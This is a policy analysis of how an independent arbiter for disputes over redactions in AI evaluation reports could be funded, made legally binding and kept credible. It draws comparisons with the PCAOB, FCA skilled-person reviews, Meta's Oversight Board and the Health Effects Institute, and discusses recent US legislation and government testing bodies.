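| Body | Who pays | Who sets the budget | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | The board, with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC |
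| Skilled-person reviews for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The firm under review | No standing budget; the FCA sets the scope of each review | The FCA, by ordering fewer or narrower reviews |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | The trust manages the money, but Meta decides how much to add | Meta, by adding less |
| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | The brands that sign it | Not specified by Kalkar and colleagues | Brands, by leaving |
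| Health Effects Institute | The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry | The institute's board approves funding for studies | Either sponsor, by giving less |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit public companies. A company that refuses to pay its fee faces legal action, so it can't punish the board for being strict. The SEC, however, can cut the board's budget. According to CFO Brew (2026), the board's members proposed a 20% cut to their own salaries in October 2025. The final 2026 budget cut members' pay by 42%, from $546,891, and the chair's by 52%, from $672,676. The total budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million. The SEC also held back 5.7% of the budget under automatic limits on federal spending, even though most of the money comes from companies.

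SEC chair Atkins defended the cut in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026) as a first step in refocusing the board on its core mission. He also compared the fee to a tax, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). He has a point, because companies that cannot refuse to pay need somebody to keep the cost down. But before the SEC voted, board member Kara Stein had pointed out that the law lets the board match private-sector salaries and called this essential to its work, according to Thomson Reuters. Such a cut would probably do more harm to an arbiter for AI, which would compete with AI developers for technical experts.

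When the FCA orders a skilled-person review, it decides what the review covers and the firm pays, so the FCA's budget does not limit how thorough the review is. But the firm usually chooses the reviewer, subject to the FCA's approval. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, firms chose the reviewer in 26 of the 31 reviews ordered in the year to March 2026, and in all eight ordered in the following three months. Reviewers may therefore have some incentive to be lenient toward the firms that hire them, as rating agencies did. The published figures don't show whether reviewers chosen by firms are more lenient.

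Meta set up a trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 with $130 million, and the board later announced another $150 million. Meta can't take this money back, and the trust can spend it only on the board. In May 2026, board co-chair Carozza announced enough new money to keep the board running through 2028, but did not give the amount (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The previous commitment was at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*.

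The longer-term prospects look worse. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Meta was looking for savings to help pay for AI infrastructure. It had also begun to refer fewer cases to the board. A trust can stop a company from retaliating over one ruling, but it gives little protection if the company gradually loses interest.

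The International Accord has a similar weakness because it relies on brands signing up voluntarily. Their fees are set on a sliding scale and depend on how many brands have signed. If a large brand left, the others would presumably have to pay more or accept a smaller programme. Kalkar and colleagues do not describe how the Accord has handled departures.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health, typically receives balanced funding from the EPA and the motor vehicle industry, according to its *HEI Sponsors*. This makes it harder for either side to dismiss the research as biased toward the other. Independent committees choose and review the studies. The arrangement dates back to at least 1986, when GAO's *Air Quality Standards* described the EPA and 24 manufacturers sharing the cost.

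That balance has recently shifted towards industry. In the year to June 2025, EPA grants for the main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry's contribution stayed at about $5.3 million (Health Effects Institute accounts). Industry's share of the two combined therefore rose from 55% to 70%. The institute's total income rose slightly because the EPA paid more for separate energy research, but it still ran a deficit of $2.5 million. According to HigherGov, the EPA awarded it $15 million over five years in September 2025, an average of $3 million a year. Public money could make an arbiter less dependent on developers, but the arbiter should be able to survive without it.

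### What a pooled fund would cover

Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay into a common fund in advance. A fund administrator would collect the money, then choose and pay an evaluator for each job. The administrator would belong to the body that licenses evaluators but be governed separately, and neither companies nor evaluators would have a role in governing it. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees.

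The administrator would pay evaluators for reaching agreed milestones, such as delivering the final assessment. It would not see the findings, because Kalkar and colleagues think that knowing them might threaten its impartiality. The same rule would suit an arbiter, since whoever pays the panel needs to know that it ruled on time but not who won.

The fund would have separate accounts for evaluations, shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration. A fifth account, the protected reserve, would pay for repeating tests, investigating incidents and checking repairs. Documented evidence of a risk would trigger spending from the reserve, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto that spending.

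In a dispute over publication, this would cover only part of the cost. If a developer disputed the finding that its monitor failed eight of ten trials, the reserve would pay for a skilled IVO panel to review it. But Kalkar and colleagues do not say who would pay the arbitration authority if the developer accepted the figure and wanted to redact it. The administration account covers "appeals", but these may only be appeals against the fund's own decisions, such as which evaluator gets a contract.

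The plan also sets aside no money specifically for an evaluator's own costs in a dispute. A developer has lawyers on staff, while a small evaluator might have to hire one and take a researcher off other work for two weeks. Without help covering these costs, it may agree to cut a passage that the arbiter would probably have let it publish.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary fund that could start sooner. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an amount they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The fund needs no new law, but a company could leave after a bad report.

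### An illustrative budget

Suppose the arbiter has the caseload described earlier, 240 disputes a year from 20 reports. Three permanent legal members take turns chairing panels, and each panel also has two technical members from a roster. The PCAOB offers a benchmark for staff costs. Thomson Reuters gives its 2026 personnel budget as $272.9 million for 817 people, or about $334,000 each. All the other unit costs here are assumptions:

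| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three legal members and four staff | 7 × $334,000 | $2,338,000 |
| Technical members | 20 reports × 2 people × 8 days × $3,000 | $960,000 |
| Secure reading rooms | 2 × $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Background checks, computers, insurance and an annual audit | Lump sum | $400,000 |
| Help with evaluators' costs | 20 reports × $15,000 | $300,000 |
| Reserve for urgent rulings and busy periods | Brings the total to $5 million | $402,000 |
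| Total | | $5,000,000 |

This comes to $250,000 per report, or about $20,800 per dispute. The FCA's skilled-person reviews usually cost much more. The 19 that finished in the year to March 2026 cost an average of £2.5 million, though three in the insurance sector cost about £208,000 each, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). An arbiter should be at the cheaper end, because it reads a finished report rather than investigating a company.

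The day rate for technical members is the least certain figure. If experts charged $6,000 a day instead of $3,000, the total would rise by almost $1 million. A second team of evaluators at each developer would double the number of reports and add about $1.3 million for technical members and help for evaluators. With three more staff, the budget would reach roughly $7.3 million.

### Charging per dispute or by annual levy

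Charging a fee for each dispute would make developers pay more if they object more, but most of the arbiter's costs stay the same however many cases it hears. If it received five reports a year instead of 20, it would still need about $4.1 million, and the cost per dispute would rise from $20,800 to about $68,000. Raising the fee that much would drive away some of the remaining cases. An arbiter funded by fees would also earn more from a developer that contested 200 passages than from one that contested ten, so it would have little reason to discourage weak objections.

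A standing levy charges each developer a fixed amount every year. The arbiter can then keep its staff through a quiet period, and no single ruling changes its income. But developers pay nothing extra to raise another objection, and careful developers subsidise careless ones.

Making the loser pay would mostly frighten evaluators, though in theory it would also discourage weak objections. Suppose an evaluator has 12 disputed passages and a 60% chance of winning each. At $20,800 per dispute, it should expect to pay about $100,000, and it would owe about $250,000 if it lost them all. It gains no money by winning, so its safest choice is to accept the cuts. Losing $250,000 would matter little to a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, which takes in that much about every 13 minutes.

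A levy with a penalty for abuse seems better. The arbiter could charge a developer for any objection that gave no reason specific to the passage, and charge more for repeat offences. Evaluators would pay only if they acted in bad faith, for example by inventing a reason why readers needed a trade secret. The penalties should reduce the other developers' levies. If the arbiter kept them, it would profit from finding fault. Kalkar and colleagues rule out a similar incentive when they say that evaluators shouldn't earn more for finding more failures.

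### Dividing the levy

The $5 million could come in equal shares or in proportion to revenue. These five developers and their revenues are invented:

| Developer | Annual revenue | Equal shares | In proportion to revenue | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| B | $25 billion | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,125,000 |
| C | $10 billion | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
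| D | $4 billion | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| E | $1 billion | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $525,000 |

Equal shares are simple, and no developer pays more than a fifth of the budget. But E pays 0.1% of its revenue, 60 times A's rate, and might decide not to host evaluators. Charging by revenue is easier on small developers, but it makes the arbiter depend on A for 60% of its income, which is dangerous if A can leave. The mixed formula reduces A's share to 40% but charges E about ten times as much as it would pay by revenue alone.

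If a law made the levy compulsory, the dependence on A would matter much less, and charging by revenue would probably be fairest. Under a voluntary scheme, the mixed formula looks safer. Either way, the rules would have to define which revenue counts. Some developers earn most of their money outside AI, from advertising for example, so a charge on total revenue could cost them far more than it would cost a rival with a similar AI business. Charging by capital spending on AI, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, would avoid some of this problem but would require companies to separate that spending from the rest.

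Developers could pay two years ahead into a trust they cannot withdraw from. The arbiter would start with $10 million, and each annual payment would cover the year after next. If A stopped paying after an unwelcome ruling, the arbiter would have two years to replace the money or reduce its costs. Members' pay should also stay fixed throughout their term, so that neither the developers nor whoever approves the budget could cut it in response to a ruling.

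## What would make the arbiter's rulings binding and accepted

A ruling has legal force if a court or regulator will make the losing side obey it. It has legitimacy if developers, evaluators and the public accept it as fair, even when they dislike the result. A ruling can have either without the other. For example, a government office could compel developers to release a passage even if hardly anyone trusted its choices. Developers might also follow a respected panel for years even though no court would enforce its decisions.

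Kalkar and colleagues want their arbitration authority's decisions to be "final and legally binding". A statute or a contract between the developer and the evaluator could give an arbiter's rulings that force. A developer could also publicly promise to obey the rulings, but it would risk only its reputation if it broke that promise.

### Contract, statute or promise

The likely consequences differ most when something goes wrong:

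| | Contract | Statute | Public promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses a ruling | The evaluator publishes anyway, or asks a court to enforce the ruling | A regulator fines the developer or publishes the passage itself | The evaluator can report the refusal, if its contract allows that |
| The developer seeks an injunction | The judge looks mainly at what the developer agreed to | The judge looks at whether the arbiter followed the law | The judge looks at the confidentiality agreement, and the promise may count for little |
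| Someone leaks the passage | Whoever signed the contract and broke it owes the agreed penalty | Penalties can also reach outsiders, with exceptions for whistleblowers | The developer may abandon the promise |

A contract is the easiest way to give rulings legal force. Most rulings under it would never reach a court, because the evaluator already has the text and the developer has agreed in advance that anything the arbiter restores can be published. The developer could still block publication if the only copy of the draft were on its own computers. The third party that holds the arbiter's notes should therefore also hold a sealed copy of the draft, and give restored passages to the evaluator after the ruling.

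In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes an arbiter's decision hard to overturn in court. A judge can set it aside for reasons such as fraud, evident bias or arbiters exceeding their powers, but would not normally reconsider whether a training method was secret. This keeps the losing side from rearguing the case, but it also makes the arbiter's mistakes hard to correct. The contract could allow one quick appeal to a second panel to fix the worst of them.

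A developer might also ask a judge to block publication. American judges are reluctant to do this, but an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement is in a much weaker position. The timetable suggested earlier leaves two days between a ruling and publication, but five working days would be fairer when the developer claims a trade secret. The evaluator could publish the rest of the report in the meantime and add the disputed passage if no judge had intervened by the deadline.

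Information that is already public does not qualify for redaction, so an evaluator who expected to lose could win by leaking the disputed passage. If the evaluator's side leaked it, the arbiter should decide the case as though the leak had not happened. If the developer's staff or an unconnected outsider leaked it, the trade-secret claim should normally fail, since rivals can already read the passage. A security claim could still succeed, because repeating an attack method in a widely read report would spread it further.

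A contract binds only those who sign it. A statute could also cover a developer that never invited an evaluator, and could let a regulator publish a passage that the developer refused to release, but it would have to respect property rights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, and that the government may owe compensation for disclosing data that a company submitted under a guarantee of confidentiality. The company had no such claim for data it submitted after the law gave notice that disclosure was possible. A statute on AI evaluation should therefore set its publication rules before developers submit any information.

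A public promise is the quickest commitment to make, but breaking it carries the smallest penalty. In September, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this kind of self-regulation could devalue independent verification.

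A developer's promise to obey an arbiter would need a public list of rulings that shows whether the developer followed each one, because reputation works best when everyone can see that a promise has been broken. Even then, the promise would be least reliable when the stakes were high. A developer a month away from a stock market listing might prefer a few bad headlines about a broken promise to the release of a finding that put investors off.

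### What the new laws provide

Several US states passed laws on independent AI evaluation in 2026, and Congress has proposals of its own. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed them as of October:

| Law or proposal | Status | Main provision | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | A state agency designates qualified IVOs | Organisations that want the designation |
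| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | AI auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | A pilot in which up to five IVOs assess AI systems | Companies that volunteer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028 | Large frontier developers, which must take part |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Assessments every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department | Very large frontier developers, which would have to take part |
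| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft of June 2026 | Audits twice a year by IVOs licensed by a federal AI testing centre | Frontier models |

The survey describes no procedure for settling publication disputes in any of the six. It covers each in only a few lines, so it may omit a minor clause, but an arbiter with power over redactions would be a major feature and hard to overlook.

Some of SB 813's provisions could still help. To earn California's designation, an organisation must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". The state might decide that an evaluator is not independent if its contracts let developers veto findings. Evaluators could then refuse such terms by pointing to the designation they would lose. But SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire any evaluator, designated or not, so a developer could hire someone less strict.

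Connecticut rewards verified companies by letting them obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If the state made this support conditional on following an arbiter's rulings, companies that valued it would have a reason to comply. Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory. But unless the state also controls who does the audit, a developer could drop an auditor who takes redactions to arbitration and hire one who accepts them.

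The Great American AI Act contains the most relevant federal provision, which would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. An evaluator facing a claim like the one over Remune could then publish with less fear of ruinous damages. A developer might argue that publishing a passage it had marked as secret was wilful misconduct. An arbiter's ruling that the passage could appear would be a good defence, so immunity and arbitration would strengthen each other. The draft would also override some state AI laws, so it is risky to base an arbiter on state law alone.

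Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Very few disputes over a redacted paragraph would come close to that threshold.

### When a developer can leave

Voluntary access can easily stop, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in September 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests leading developers' models before release, but the developers are not obliged to provide them. Stan reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) that Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to certain US organisations and that the company was working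 with the US government to expand access.

On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

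Neither company publicly gave its own reason for holding back the newer models. According to Stan, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report about the request.

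On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give the institute early access without displeasing the administration.

The companies could withhold the models without breaking a contract or explaining themselves to anyone, though none of these accounts suggests that they were punishing the institute for an unwelcome finding. An arbiter could have done nothing about it, because an evaluator without access to a model can't produce a draft for the two sides to dispute.

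A developer could use the same freedom to escape an arbiter. Suppose that hosting evaluators is worth $20 million a year to a developer, because customers and insurers trust it more, and that each ruling against it costs an average of $1 million. The developer has 48 disputes a year, and the arbiter thinks it should lose 24 of them. Those losses would cost $24 million, so the developer would save $4 million a year by leaving. An arbiter who guesses this might rule against it only 19 times to keep it in the scheme. Five passages that should have been published would stay secret, even though the developer never threatened to leave.

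The arbiter could be stricter if developers had more to lose by leaving. If large customers refused to buy from developers that had left, hosting evaluators might be worth $30 million to the developer, and it would stay even after losing all 24 cases. A legal duty to undergo evaluation would do more to keep developers from leaving, especially if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

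Contracts can also make leaving less useful to a developer. A contract could require six months' notice and have the arbiter still rule on every evaluation that had already begun. Leaving would then let the developer avoid future findings, but not suppress a passage already in dispute. The evaluator should be free to announce when it received the notice and which disputes were pending, so that readers can judge the timing for themselves.

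With terms like these, a voluntary arbiter could probably rule against a developer on most ordinary passages. It would be least dependable when a finding threatened a major product, because the developer might then gain more than it lost by leaving. If all the leading developers signed a joint agreement, a departure would be more noticeable. But if the largest developer left, the others would have to reveal things their biggest rival could keep secret, and some would probably leave too.

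### The government as an interested party

Governments also have reasons to keep evaluation findings secret. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models from leading developers and used to publish some of the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June 9, 2026 Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The sources said officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models internally.

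The pause in CAISI's publishing came a week after Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a letter in which Budd, a Republican senator, describes the order. The order told three agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd agreed that the government had to protect critical infrastructure, but asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

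Budd's letter referred only to "reports" of a pause, but later coverage supports them. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has not stopped publishing entirely. On November 24 its parent institute, NIST, requested public comments on draft guidance in an announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), though guidance on how to evaluate models is much less sensitive than findings about a particular one.

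The administration has also kept its own testing rules largely secret. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the details, and Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported on September 15 that the government had handed over 132 pages. Officials later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which had asked developers to hold models back from Britain, sent the letter refusing to release them.

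Some of this secrecy may be justified. Officials may know about an attack that no private arbiter has heard of, and a detailed test result could help the attacker. But a government that ran the arbiter would often have an interest in the outcome. In June, Anthropic disabled a model after a White House directive (PBS, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*). Later that month, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, and Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). If an evaluator found a serious flaw in a model that officials had approved, the finding would embarrass them as well as the developer.

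A government's bias would sometimes favour publication. Earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Officials in a dispute with a company might want its failures published. Budd's letter praises the centre for publishing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a government-run arbiter might also release that kind of finding more readily than a similar one about an American rival.

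Political control could also make rulings less consistent. The centre's new director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director and reportedly one of the officials behind the pause, was leaving by November, as Otto reported in *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people quoted by the Associated Press think closer ties to the White House could bring it more money and prominence. Those gains might help the centre test models, but they would not make it a more neutral judge of what to publish. Both federal proposals would nonetheless involve the Commerce Department or its testing centre in licensing IVOs.

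Governments should be able to give evidence to an arbiter but not to vote. An agency that feared a security risk could object in writing by the developer's deadline, naming the passage and the harm. A private arbiter could not overrule a valid legal ban on publication, just as the classification appeals panel cannot overrule the President. Unless the ban forbids it, the evaluator should state that the government ordered the omission, so that readers do not blame the developer or the arbiter.

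### What could earn acceptance

The public seems to like the idea of independent experts. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the concept and 56% would trust independent experts to develop safeguards for AI. But few people have seen the idea in practice. Support for an actual arbiter would depend on its rulings, which developers and evaluators will judge mainly by what they have to lose.

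Publishing the arbiter's reasons and how often each developer wins would help reassure both sides. But an even split would not prove that the arbiter was fair, for the same reason that the classification panel's reversal rate does not measure overclassification. It could even mean that the arbiter was always upholding half of the objections to look balanced. A developer with ten good objections could then add ten bad ones and expect to win ten, though not necessarily the good ones.

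Outside review would be better evidence. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to check a random selection of IVOs' evaluations, as well as those with the most serious consequences and any that prompt credible complaints. An arbiter could accept similar checks, in which reviewers with the right clearances would read the confidential file and decide each case again without seeing the original ruling.

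Reviewing a small sample of rulings would reveal only serious flaws in an arbiter. Suppose reviewers re-decide a random 24 of a year's 240 cases and disagree with three of the rulings. That is 12.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 32%. Even if all three rulings had favoured developers, that would be weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased arbiter's three mistakes would all favour developers one time in eight. The reviewers would need several years of results, or a larger sample, to detect a moderate bias.

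Balanced appointments would make people more willing to trust the arbiter before it had a record. The arbiter could publish who nominated each member and how each one voted, so people could see if members with industry backgrounds sided with developers in nearly every case. But a developer could also see which members supported it and offer them jobs later. Publishing a member's votes only after their cooling-off period had ended would reduce this risk, but the record would be less useful until then.

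An arbiter would lose evaluators' trust quickly if developers could use its rulings to silence whistleblowers. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But a dangerous AI system may not break any law, and laws that protect a company's employees may not cover embedded evaluators who work for someone else.

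The agreement should state that a ruling determines only what appears in the public report. Evaluators, the developer's staff and the arbiters themselves should remain free to report a serious danger in confidence to the developer's board or a relevant regulator. Giving the same material to a newspaper could still bring a penalty. Developers may accept this exception more readily if the recipients must keep trade secrets confidential.

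### Whether an arbiter would make suppression look fair

Today, readers know that a developer made the cuts in a report and can be suspicious of them. An arbiter could remove that suspicion while restoring little of the missing text. If it upheld 28 of 30 cuts, the developer could announce that an independent panel had approved nearly all its redactions. Readers would see only two more passages but might trust the report far more than they should.

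This is a serious objection, and it would be decisive against an arbiter that upheld cuts carelessly. Outside review would help detect such an arbiter. Evaluators should also be able to leave. The agreement could expire after two years unless the evaluators chose to renew it after seeing the reviewers' results. To survive, the arbiter would then have to keep evaluators as well as developers.

Where the arbiter upholds a cut, the report could state that the arbiter found the passage to be a trade secret and did not assess whether the remaining evidence supports the conclusions. The evaluator would still publish its materiality statement, and could say that it disagreed with the ruling as long as it did not reveal the passage. The contract could forbid the developer from presenting a ruling as an endorsement of its model's safety.

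These rules would not help much if the secrets were genuine. An arbiter might have upheld many of Anthropic's cuts to METR's November report because the evidence could have helped rivals speed up their research. Readers would then have known that Anthropic had a good reason for the cuts, but they still could not have checked most of METR's best evidence, so they would have been right to give METR's conclusions less weight.
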